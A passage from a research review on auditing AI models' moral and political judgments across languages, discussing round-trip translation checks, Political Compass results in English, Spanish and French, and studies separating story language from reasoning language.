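A model might repair a bad intermediate translation on the way back, which would hide the error from anyone reading the English. Skorobogat and colleagues tested for this by sending 60 more sentences through the same eight sequences. They chose sentences with idioms, ambiguous words, shifts of register and confusing grammar. The models ranked almost exactly as they had on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers also read the translations by hand and found that the stronger models often kept awkward phrasing instead of fixing it, apparently because the prompt asked for a faithful translation.

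I would give the ranking result little weight in an audit, because the rankings would also agree if every model repaired a similar share of its errors.

 Direct evidence requires knowing where the errors are.

Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in translated manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, for instance by weakening "must" to "should" or deleting a "not". He then had a small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translate the altered text into English. Excluding errors that deleted a condition, 87 percent were still visible in the English. After he trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 67 percent. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94 to 30 percent.

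Over the same training, the back-translations' overlap with the English manuals rose from 50.9 to 70.7 on a standard measure. The model had learned the usual wording of such manuals, so it tended to write "must" where the altered translation had "should". On unaltered text, 21.1 percent of its back-translations were word-for-word copies of the English manual, up from 1.3 percent before training.

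This model was very small and had specialised training, and general-purpose translators may behave better. But the words it restored, "must" and "should", are central to ethical questions. Translators might also restore lost details in famous dilemmas. A large model's training data probably includes many English copies of the trolley problem, so the model could reproduce the standard wording from a German version that had lost a detail. Using newly written questions reduces that risk.

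### Implication and blame

Audits normally use one pivot language at a time. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) did this in *M-GATE*, where they had 53 models translate the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and directly back into English. For nearly every sentence, they described the meaning that had to survive, including anything the speaker only implied. Three smaller models then scored the returned English from 1 to 5 against that description.

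One example from their scoring guide begins "I'm not saying he lied, but the figures he presented don't quite match" and goes on to mention the source documents. The speaker is hinting at dishonesty while leaving room to deny it. A returned version that reads "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" scores 3, because the literal content is intact but the accusation is lost. If the user then asks whether to tell the man's employer, the model could reasonably give different advice for the two versions, since the first suggests possible fraud and the second describes what may be an arithmetic mistake.

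Across the models, sentences with implied content were among the hardest, averaging 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simple control sentences averaged 0.79. When Burkert and colleagues searched for harder material, they found that strong models handled numbers, dates and counterfactuals well. The models most consistently lost information about who did what. When only the context shows which of two people a pronoun refers to, they tended to keep the events but omit the people. In the paper's example, "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed". An auditor can't ask a model to allocate blame if the question no longer identifies who acted.

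The benchmark leaves out deliberately ambiguous sentences, because a translator has to choose one reading. Ethical questions often contain accidental ambiguities, such as "friend" in the tax example, and some moral words have no exact counterpart in the other language. The German "Schuld" covers fault, guilt and blame. In English, a driver can be at fault for a collision without being guilty of anything, so a question about fault becomes harsher if it comes back from German as a question about guilt.

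On the harder half of the sentences, the average score was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in training, was 0.86. Maltese scored 0.74, much higher than its small share would predict, perhaps because the European Union produces so many official translations. Newer models are narrowing the gap. Average scores for the low-resource group rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over models released between 2024 and mid-2026, and the best recent ones reach about 0.74. For now, a verdict that flips after translation through Fijian is more likely to reflect a bad translation than one that flips after translation through German.

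### A plainer voice

A round trip can keep every fact and still change how the writer sounds. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, used this effect to compare AI-written text with a version that had the same content in different words. They translated the text into Japanese and back, one sentence at a time. The returned text generally used word combinations that were more common and had fewer oddities, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). They cite earlier studies in which translation made vocabulary and grammar less rich and removed traces of the author.

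The changes were smaller in essays than in chats and coding sessions, and smallest for older models with a more ordinary style. All of this text came from AI systems, so the size of the effect on human-written questions is uncertain.

In an audit, round-trip translation might turn a desperate message in broken sentences into a tidy enquiry that states the same facts but seems to come from a calmer person. M-GATE could still give the translation full marks, because its scoring ignores register when the meaning is preserved. Whether a reversed verdict then counts against the judge depends on the question. Tone should not affect whether it is wrong to steal from an employer, but signs of panic are a good reason to change the advice on whether to confront a parent tonight.

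The paraphrase control can help show whether lost tone changed the verdicts, if the paraphrase is also plain in tone. If a neutral English rewording changes the verdicts as much as translation into German and back does, the loss of tone is a likely cause.

### Back-translation as a filter for study materials

Researchers who study models in a dozen languages rarely read all those languages, so they use back-translation to check their prompts. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) used it in studying how the prompting language affects political neutrality. The prompts were built from short phrases such as "climate change" and "in favor of", which Claude Opus 4.7 translated into 15 languages, producing 1,770 phrases to check. Two other systems translated these back into English, and a separate model rated how well each phrase matched its source.

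After translation away and back, 46.2 percent of the phrases were exactly the same with one system and 63.2 percent with the other. The rating model still gave 88.9 percent of the phrases its top score for equivalence. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that requiring an exact match is too strict for short phrases, because a correct translation often returns as a synonym. For example, "supporting" came back from Spanish as "in favor of".

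In one study, each word that set a prompt's stance belonged to a set of five near-synonyms. Of 450 back-translations of these words, 70 returned the exact source word and 129 returned another word from the same set. The listed synonyms therefore account for about a third of the 380 mismatches. The other 251 may be good synonyms that were not on the list, or they may be errors.

The rating model also flagged 29 of the 225 translated stance words as possibly having the wrong polarity, an error that could turn support into opposition and would matter far more than a clumsy synonym. Human review of these words was unfinished, and the paper does not state how many are wrong.

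Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, used back-translation to choose among translations. They took 600 questions from an online forum about personal relationships and work, and generated 32 candidate translations of each question in each of 12 languages. They translated every candidate back into English four times, with some randomness, and used embeddings to measure how similar each result was to the original question. They kept the five candidates with the highest average similarity and picked the one whose scores varied least. An ambiguous translation tends to come back differently each time, so its scores vary more.

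The paper shows the five Korean finalists for "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?" The English glosses below are approximate.

| Korean candidate, in English | Average similarity | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| How can one ask parents to respect my privacy? (impersonal) | 0.978 | 0.000000 |
| How should I ask my parents to respect my privacy? (conversational) | 0.974 | 0.000017 |
| How can one ask parents to respect privacy? (formal) | 0.961 | 0.000109 |
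| How can one ask parents to respect privacy? (formal, with honorific) | 0.931 | 0.000400 |
| How would my parents respect my privacy? | 0.929 | 0.000016 |

The last candidate is wrong because in it the user is no longer asking how to make a request. It still scores 0.929, close to the average of 0.928 for the translations chosen across the study. Its variance is the second lowest, so without the first candidate, the rule would have picked it from the remaining four. Low variance shows that a translation has one stable reading, but that reading may be wrong.

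An embedding summarises a whole sentence, and most of this one survived, including the parents, the respect and the privacy. Changing one small word can have the same modest effect on the score while reversing the ethics. "You must not tell her" and "you need not tell her" differ by one word, and a careless translator could easily confuse them in German, where "du musst nicht" means "you need not". Oksanen cites an adversarial test in which even a strong model for estimating translation quality missed deleted negations and words swapped for their opposites.

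The winning candidate has a subtler problem. It refers to the parents without the usual honorific and ends like a question in a written text, while the runner-up sounds like a person asking for advice. English does not mark these differences, so back-translation could not have revealed them.

### When a person has to read the translation

The human check an audit needs depends on what the judge will read. In a question round trip the judge sees only English, so an English speaker can compare the two versions, but one reader is not enough. When three professional linguists scored 300 of M-GATE's round trips, pairs of them gave the same score only 51 percent of the time and came within one point 79 percent of the time. The average score of the three model judges correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average. That correlation is high enough to use the model judges to find suspicious questions,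 but not to certify that the remaining questions kept their meaning.

In an answer round trip, the judge reads the German or Korean text itself, and someone who knows the language should check that text. Someone who reads only the English would not notice a literal translation of "tit for tat" or a missing honorific. Oksanen also describes a study of 52 users in which back-translation raised their confidence in their translations without improving the translations.

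A model can do some of the bilingual reading. Oksanen trained a second copy of EuroLLM to compare the English and the translation directly, and it caught 91 percent of the planted errors, up from 19 percent before training. But most of its alerts on genuine Finnish translations were false, so a person still had to sort them.

An auditor who cannot have a bilingual reader check every translation could start with those that automatic checks flag, and add every question whose meaning depends on a negation, an obligation or who did what. Reading a random sample of the remaining questions would show how often the checks miss errors. For low-resource languages, where the translators and the automatic checks are both weakest, a bilingual reader should check every question.

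## Asking the same question after translating it away and back

Most researchers who translate moral dilemmas also translate them back into English to check whether the translation kept the meaning. They don't then ask the model the back-translated question, though this would take only one more prompt.

Four studies translated ethical questions from English into other languages and back, but used the second English version only to check the translation. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) used Google's translation service to translate dilemmas about personal, professional and community duties into six languages and back, and the researchers checked the meaning by hand. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) did the same with nine dilemmas. Native speakers of five of the six languages also read those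 translations and suggested changing a word or two in each. For Arabic, back-translation is the only check the paper mentions. *Geometry of Values* (2026) back-translated a small sample of its dilemmas. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) scored how similar the back-translated scenarios were to the originals, and found noticeably less word overlap for Zulu than for the other languages.

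Only one published study appears to have asked models questions of value again after translating them into another language and back, and its questions are political. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, César Ciappa and Milagros Onofri reported it in October 2026 in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The direct evidence is therefore limited to 62 statements, five models and one pivot language.

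### The Political Compass in three languages

The Political Compass places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Of its 62 statements, 18 count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. The researchers gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, and asked the models to rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Newer models have since overtaken all five. Four runs at temperature 0.5 produced 3,711 usable answers out of a planned 3,720.

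All five models scored left of center on the economic axis in every language, but their positions moved. GPT-3.5 went from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, while Qwen-2.5 barely changed. Of the ten pairs of models on each axis, four or five switched order between English and either Spanish or French. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 units apart on the social axis in English.

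To check whether the official translations had caused these differences, the researchers compared all 62 statements in English and Spanish before looking at any answers, and flagged ten whose meaning differed. They also used DeepL, a machine translation service, to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements were worded differently from the official version.

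They recalculated each gap between languages 10,000 times on random resamplings of the statements. They counted a gap as robust if it nearly always kept its sign, meaning that it did not depend on a handful of statements. Leaving out the ten flagged statements did not change the sign of any robust Spanish–English gap. Thirteen of the 30 gaps were robust with the official versions. With DeepL's versions, twelve of those stayed robust and six others became robust. Qwen's economic gap between Spanish and French changed direction, from −0.312 to +1.062. About three of the ranking reversals on each axis appeared with both the official and the DeepL version of a language.

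Results on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also varied by language, but often for different models than on the Political Compass. GPT-3.5, for example, moved to the economic right in Spanish on the Political Compass but not on this test. Scoring may explain some of the disagreement. In an earlier working paper, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (2026), the same researchers note that the IDRlabs test has no official weights, so they devised their own.

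Several of its 36 statements are ethical as much as political, including ones on assisted suicide and capital punishment. But the researchers translated only the Political Compass into German and back, so nobody knows how far the results below apply to moral questions. Unlike a political statement, which gives a general opinion in one sentence, a dilemma describes people and events, so a translator has more detail to lose but also more context for getting it right.

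### What changed after the trip through German

For the round trip, DeepL translated each of the three official questionnaires into German and back into its original language. This reworded 53 of the 62 English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. The models then answered the back-translated versions in English, Spanish and French.

Eleven of the thirteen robust gaps remained after the round trip, with the same sign. The exceptions were GPT-3.5's economic gap between Spanish and English, which went from +2.125 to −0.031, and GPT-5.2's social gap between French and English. Five new robust gaps appeared, four of them between Spanish and English. The table gives the economic gaps before and after the round trip. A positive number means the score was more right-wing in the first language.

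| Model | Spanish minus English | French minus English | Spanish minus French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 → −0.03 | +4.78 → +2.59 | −2.66 → −2.63 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 → −1.91 | −0.94 → −2.03 | +0.88 → +0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 → −1.03 | −1.72 → −3.06 | +1.63 → +2.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 → −1.47 | +0.31 → −0.50 | −0.31 → −0.97 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 → −1.56 | −1.31 → −1.53 | −0.41 → −0.03 |

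On average, the Spanish–English gap changed by 1.31 units and the French–English gap by 1.13, but the Spanish–French gap changed by only 0.44. The difference is clearest for GPT-3.5, whose two gaps with English fell by about 2.2 units each while its Spanish–French gap hardly changed. This suggests that the English questionnaire changed most. The study's other figures support this, since four of the five models scored between 0.906 and 2.469 units further to the economic right on the English statements that had been translated away and back than on the originals.

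So GPT-3.5's Spanish–English gap probably vanished because its English score moved towards its Spanish one. The same rewording created or enlarged a gap for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen. An auditor who looked only at GPT-3.5's gap might have concluded that rewording had removed a false difference between the languages.

One plausible explanation for several models moving in the same direction is that a few English statements came back with a different meaning, so the models were all answering the same altered statements. Another possibility is that models trained on similar text share a sensitivity to certain words. To tell which is right, someone would have to compare the 53 changed statements with the originals. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the official Spanish version, but the article doesn't describe one for the returned versions.

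### High correlations and large shifts

The answers to individual statements look much steadier than the coordinates. The researchers averaged each model's answers over the four runs, then correlated the answers to the original statements with those to the returned ones. Across all models, the correlation was 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlations, between 0.79 and 0.82, while those for the other models were all about 0.90 or higher.

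Answers can correlate at 0.92 while the economic score moves by up to 2.469 units. With the official wording, the Spanish–English gap on that axis averaged 0.80 in absolute value. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found similar language shifts, of 0.5 to 0.8 points, across 14 languages. Rewording the English statements therefore moved four models by more than a change of language typically does.

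This is partly because a correlation is unaffected by any shift that all the answers share. If a model answered every statement exactly one step higher after the round trip, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation also covers all 62 statements, whereas the economic score depends on 18.

The scoring weights also matter, because the correlation treats every step between answers as equal and the score does not. Levy Yeyati and colleagues list the weights in the working paper. For one economic statement, the four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are worth −7, −5, 0 and 2 points, and the total over all economic statements is divided by 8. Moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" changes the score by 0.25 units, but moving from "disagree" to "agree" changes it by 0.625. Depending on the statement, that middle step is worth between 0.5 and 1 unit.

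Suppose a model strongly disagrees with 10 statements, disagrees with 21, agrees with 21 and strongly agrees with 10. After the round trip, four economic statements with the weights above change from "disagree" to "agree", and nothing else changes. The correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.97, yet the economic score moves 2.5 units to the right. If two statements had changed in each direction instead, the correlation would have been 0.96 and the score would not have moved. The correlation roughly measures how much the answers changed, but the score depends on whether the changes are all in the same direction.

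The study does not report a flip rate, which would be 4 out of 62, or 6 percent, in both versions of this example. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure for value questions: the share of questions on which a model's most probable answer changes. This measure misses shifts that leave the most probable answer the same, so they also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two answer distributions with their average. A round-trip audit could report both measures and the direction of the changes.

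### Noise between sessions

The models answered the original and the returned questionnaires in separate sessions, so the researchers caution that differences between the two sets of answers cannot be attributed to wording alone. A company can change a model between sessions without changing its name.

Chance probably can't explain the English shifts. The study gives the variance of each model's score across the four runs. If the returned version is about as variable as the original, two four-run averages would typically differ by 0.2 to 0.5 units by chance, depending on the model. The smallest of the four shifts was 0.906.

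The working paper offers a rough check on differences between sessions. In January and February 2026, the researchers gave the official English and Spanish questionnaires to the same five models at temperature zero. The economic gaps differed from those in the October study by 0.37 units on average, much less than the 1.31 units by which the round trip through German changed them. The temperature and the number of runs also changed between the studies, but this probably makes the 0.37 too high, if anything.

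The nine English, five Spanish and three French statements that came back word for word would be a better control for noise and for the change of session. The article does not report their results separately, but the researchers say they will release their data on publication, so anyone could then make the comparison. Two of the nine English statements are also among those that contribute most to the social gap between Spanish and English, so the English side of the test left some of the most influential wording unchanged.

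### Letting a machine choose the wording

The models never saw the German text, so this was a test of paraphrase, and the researchers describe it as one. People who write paraphrases by hand may favour versions that produce the answer they expect, even unintentionally. Using DeepL helps avoid this because the same automatic procedure reworded all three questionnaires, through a language that was not part of the comparison.

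Other studies have kept more control over the wording. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) kept the Political Compass statements unchanged and varied only the request before them, using eleven versions such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". This keeps each statement's meaning fixed, but it can't show whether the model is sensitive to the statement's wording. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each policy statement, and native speakers confirmed that a sample of 60 were correct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model rewrite their moral conflicts, and two reviewers checked 100 of the results. Both found that the central conflict was preserved in all 100, and 94 percent passed every check, including one for unintended changes.

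The auditor can't control which words a round trip changes. "The country spends too much on welfare" might go into German with "Sozialhilfe" and come back as "The country spends too much on social assistance". A bilingual reader might well accept this, since both phrases refer to the same payments. But "welfare" has a stigma in American English that "social assistance" lacks, so a model that agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second may be responding to a real difference in tone. Similar changes to several economic statements could together move a score by as much as the study observed.

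Counting changed words does not show whether a statement kept its meaning. The median overlap between an original statement and its returned version was 0.63 in English, 0.57 in Spanish and 0.68 in French, but one changed word can alter the meaning, as with "must not" and "need not". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in one version and "to shave him" in the other. Twelve of the thirteen words are the same, and a model that condemned both acts equally would be mistaken. In another pair, copying a classmate's answer sheet became copying a classmate's notes about the exam. Both people and GPT-4o-mini judged the second less harshly.

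Wording can also matter far more than it did here if the auditor varies it more. Amayuelas and colleagues had models write short political texts and measured how far each neutral text leaned to one side. Differences among texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic made up 88 percent of the variation, and the share was the same at temperature zero. However, their prompts also asked for different genres and aspects of the topic, so this figure doesn't show how much translating a sentence would affect the results.

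The auditor's choice of pivot language affects how much the wording changes. Clark and colleagues chose Japanese because languages unrelated to English tend to produce more varied paraphrases. *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018) predicted, without testing it, that a distant pivot such as Chinese would remove more of a writer's style but return worse sentences. German is closely related to English, which may be why more of the English statements came back unchanged than of the Spanish or French ones. Translating through Japanese would probably have reworded more of the 62 English statements but also changed the meaning of more of them.

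## Asking in another language and comparing the answers

The models in the Political Compass experiment received no German text. In an answer round trip they would receive German, but the auditor would also have to translate their replies back into English.

Comparing the answers is easy if the model must write Y or N in every language, because the auditor only has to compare letters. Answers in words are slightly riskier. In Japanese, "yes" in reply to "Should I not report her?" normally means "you should not", so a program that only translates the word could record the wrong verdict. Ratings from one to five need no translation, but the labels on the scale must be equally strong in both languages.

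Free text is much harder to translate back into English. "I wouldn't report her yet" and "I wouldn't report her" differ by one word, which a translator could drop. The auditor can avoid translation by having a person or program extract the verdict directly from the German reply, but that person or program must be as accurate in German as in English.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

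Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asking in Chinese instead of English can therefore change both the text the model reads and the language it reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately.

The study used 847 stories from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language. The prompt set the reasoning language, for example with "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This gave four combinations of story language and reasoning language. Models gave each verdict as Y or N. Nine models completed all four combinations, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, which newer models have since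 surpassed.

In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for only six months. A model working entirely in English condemned the parents, but the same model working entirely in Chinese sided with them. When the story was in one language and the reasoning in the other, the verdict followed the language of the reasoning.

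The table shows the average effect of each change across the nine models. The first two rows give the change in the share of people judged to be in the wrong. The last two give the flip rate, averaged here from each model's figures.

| | Reddit stories | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share judged wrong, story language | 3.46 points | 3.34 points |
| Change in share judged wrong, reasoning language | 7.16 points | 6.88 points |
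| Flip rate, story language | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Flip rate, reasoning language | 17.8% | 13.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, in which the reasoning language has about twice the effect of the story's language. But changing the story's language flipped at least as many individual verdicts. Those flips mostly cancelled out, whereas reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient. In 13,017 comparisons on the Reddit stories, changing only the reasoning language flipped 2,518 verdicts, 1,710 from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 808 the other way, a net shift of 6.9 percentage points.

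The exact ratio is uncertain because the verdict rates listed for individual models do not average to the headline figures. The listed rates give average shifts of 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for story language on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. Some entries are probably wrong, such as Grok 4's rate on the Reddit stories, which moves by about 19 points when the reasoning language changes even though only 12 percent of its verdicts reportedly flipped. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both the headline figures and the averages of the listed rates.

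The experiment also didn't measure how often verdicts change by chance, since each model judged each story only once per condition, at temperature zero. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found flip rates of 4 to 13 percent when they reran similar stories unchanged, so noise could account for much of the 13 to 18 percent in the table. Noise is a poor explanation for the shift towards leniency, because random flips would not consistently favour one language.

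### Reasoning in Chinese or playing a Chinese speaker

The instruction that set the reasoning language also gave the model the persona of a native speaker. This matters most for Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model whose verdicts changed more than any other's. Ernie never complied when told to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas, yet it judged 43.6 percent of the people to be in the wrong under that instruction and 31.5 percent under the Chinese one. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, something other than the reasoning language must have caused the difference, most likely the persona.

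Among the six models that followed the English instruction more than 90 percent of the time, changing the reasoning language moved the verdicts by 5.17 points and changing the story language moved them by 3.54. The larger effect of reasoning language therefore does not depend on models that followed the instruction less often, but it is well short of double the effect of story language.

Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation on 30 stories by telling three models to answer in Chinese while applying the moral standards they would use in English. Ernie's flip rate fell from 50.0 to 36.7 percent, Qwen's from 28.6 to 25.0 and Claude's from 11.5 to 7.7. The changes for Qwen and Claude seem to amount to one story each.

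The models' explanations suggest another possibility, that a model may take the language of a story as a clue to where the people in it live. In one Reddit story, a couple who have lost their home to their child's medical debts are staying with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. The English verdict was that the sister had imposed an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. The Chinese verdict was that homeowners may set basic rules, and the explanation added that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, though nothing in the original story places the family in China. An auditor could test this possibility by naming the country in both versions and checking whether the verdicts then agree.

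### Could the translations explain the difference?

A translation error cannot explain the effect of reasoning language, because that comparison uses the same text both times. This is the best argument against a translation artefact, but it does not apply to the comparison between English and Chinese stories.

Li and colleagues had five language models rate the moral themes, such as harm or loyalty, in each version of the stories. They report an average difference between the languages of less than 0.025 in Cohen's d, which divides a difference in averages by the spread of the data. They contrast this with behavioural effects above 1.6, but those figures measure how much more lenient the models were than humans (1.64 on the Reddit stories and 2.06 on the Chinese dilemmas). The relevant shift, from all-English to all-Chinese, has an absolute d of 0.64.

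That is still much larger than 0.025, but the low average bias rules out only translations that consistently make people look better or worse. If half the faulty translations made the narrator look worse and the other half better, the average bias would be zero and verdicts would flip in both directions. Changing the story's language produced this pattern.

Some of the translations were concerning. The translating models had instructions to make cultural adaptations where appropriate, so YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and "frenemy" became "plastic sister". In another story, a sister-in-law "lives at home" while her mother pays many of her bills. In the translation, she is about sixty and "lies flat" at home, which is Chinese slang for opting out of effort. Unless the rest of the original story supports these changes, they make her less sympathetic to the Chinese reader. But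 two bilingual reviewers checked a random sample and found that the translations preserved the meaning and moral framing.

A replication with Google Translate is more reassuring. Across the eight models that completed it, changing the reasoning language moved the verdicts by 7.79 points, and changing the story language moved them by 3.35. But the overall shift from all-English to all-Chinese fell from 5.57 points with the original translations to 2.63 with Google's. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but it leaves the size of the overall effect uncertain.

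### Comparing free text without translating it back

Amayuelas and colleagues, whose checks on translated phrases came up earlier, compared political writing across languages without translating it into English. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral.

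The researchers trained a simple classifier on embeddings of each cell's passages to separate "for" from "against", then used it to score the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The average of these scores is the cell's *neutral point*. They did this with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. Because each cell has its own classifier, Thai passages are compared only with other Thai passages by the same model on the same topic.

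The drawback is that the scale can differ between languages. A passage's position depends on both extremes, so if a model argues against immigration more mildly in one language than in another, the same neutral passage can receive a different position. This is a realistic concern, since an AI judge found that the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it, in every language.

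Amayuelas and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in neutral points each factor explained:

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences within cells | 88.0% | not included |

The headline result is that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. Language accounts for 62 percent of the systematic variance and the choice of model for 12 percent, but systematic variance is only 12 percent of the total.

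Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. On public transport, the neutral point in Chinese was about 1.2 units further towards the "for" side than in Portuguese, and the gap ran in the same direction in all 11 models. On other topics, the gap narrowed or reversed, so an auditor cannot correct for language by subtracting a fixed "Chinese lean". The neutral points were not significantly related to public opinion in the World Values Survey on any of the 11 topics tested, though 16 languages are too few to detect a modest relationship.

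The models largely shared the pattern. The average of ten models' results predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61. The models may have learned similar associations from similar training data, but they also received the same translated prompts, so a quirk in the Thai wording would affect them all.

To judge how much wording could matter, the researchers measured the effect of replacing one near-synonym with another in a neutral prompt, such as "about" with "regarding". After correction for sampling noise, this moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. The researchers argue that a new translation would have to matter much more than a synonym to explain the language effect. But a new translation could change several phrases at once, so the choice of translation might still explain the effect. A second,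 independent set of translations would help settle the question.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88 percent of variation within cells to differences between the ten neutral prompts, but some of it may be measurement error. Each classifier was trained on only 20 passages, and its scores for individual passages correlated with human ratings at 0.34, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. Averages over many passages were much more reliable. An auditor who compares one English essay with one Thai essay on the same topic will therefore learn very little about the effect of language.

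### When the model struggles with the language

The models in these two studies were mostly large and fairly capable in the languages tested. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested seven smaller open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in English, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. They translated two English benchmarks. MoralExceptQA has 148 scenarios about when it is acceptable to break a rule, and ETHICS has more than 130,000 on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality.

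Farid and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which measures agreement with the benchmark's labels and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. English usually scored highest, and Hindi and Urdu often scored lowest. On MoralExceptQA, for instance, Llama 3.1 scored 0.71 in English and 0.56 in Urdu. The Hindi and Urdu verdicts also tended to differ from those in the other languages, which the researchers attribute partly to culture and partly to limited training data.

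Limited ability explains many of the results at least as well as a difference in values does. On the virtue questions, which ask whether a character shows a given trait, Mistral scored 0.88 in English but 0.23 in Hindi and 0.22 in Urdu. Random guessing would have done better, so the model was probably giving nearly the same answer to most questions rather than expressing a South Asian view of virtue.

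Many replies were also unusable. OLMo 2 gave a complete answer in the required format for only 14 percent of the Chinese MoralExceptQA scenarios, and Phi-4-mini did so for 31 percent of the German ones. The F1 scores exclude unusable replies, so a model's English and Chinese scores can be based on quite different sets of scenarios.

The MoralExceptQA labels cause a further problem because the researchers rounded the share of people who found an action acceptable into a yes or a no. A scenario that 51 percent approved of therefore counts as permissible, and a model that rejects it is penalized as much as one that rejects a scenario nearly everyone approved of. A lower score in Urdu could reflect different values, a poor grasp of Urdu or a near-even split among the original respondents.

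Farid and colleagues also estimated which moral values best predicted each verdict. In one analysis, language about purity was a stronger predictor in English than in Hindi or Urdu, contrary to what they expected from surveys of those populations. They conclude that such mismatches probably reflect the training data rather than the values of the people who speak the language.

### Why some studies find little difference

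In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six frontier models in nine languages to rate the acceptability of actions such as tax evasion and nepotism on a scale from one to five. Powdthavee hypothesized that models would be more tolerant of rule-breaking in languages whose speakers live with weaker institutions.

The languages did not differ in the predicted way when the stories named the institutional problem openly. Ratings of stories that only hinted at the problem varied more between languages than ratings of ordinary personal dilemmas did, but the differences were still small, with a standard deviation between languages of 0.04 to 0.34 of a point, depending on the story. Across all nine languages, differences in ratings were not significantly related to differences between institutions. Powdthavee sees a clearer relationship with Chinese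 left out, but decided to leave it out after looking at the results.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from how the answers are measured. If a yes-or-no question has its cut-off at 3, a small rise in the rating from 2.9 to 3.1 reverses the answer, while a larger one from 1.2 to 1.9 leaves it unchanged. Powdthavee also averaged the ratings over all six models before comparing languages. If Hindi made one model stricter and another more lenient, the average could stay the same. Li and colleagues found this kind of cancellation when they changed the language of the stories.

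Whether an auditor finds a model consistent can also depend on which topics the questions cover. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions from international surveys of values, repeating each question ten times per language. The model rated cheating on taxes and taking bribes near "never justifiable" almost everywhere, with very little variation between countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than the human respondents' did.

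Answers at the end of a scale can also hide a difference. If a model is slightly more tolerant of bribery in one language, both ratings may still round to 1. Harder cases, such as a small payment to get a sick child seen sooner, would be more likely to show the difference.

The choice of languages and models also affects the comparison. English, Chinese and Spanish have plenty of training text, while Urdu has much less. Li and colleagues left two models out of their main comparison because they would not reason in Chinese. Farid and colleagues kept models that often failed to produce a usable answer. Screening models for basic ability in each language first would make their moral disagreements easier to interpret, but the results would then be little guide to what Urdu speakers get from weaker models.

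Auditors can check comprehension by also asking factual questions about the same stories, such as who asked for the paternity test and whether the girlfriend agreed. If a model answers these correctly in both languages and still gives different verdicts, poor comprehension is a less likely explanation.

### Training the inconsistency away

If a model gives different answers in different languages, its developer can train it to give consistent answers across them. Liu and colleagues developed a method for this called direct consistency optimization. It requires matching questions and candidate answers in two languages, but it doesn't need labels showing which answers are correct.

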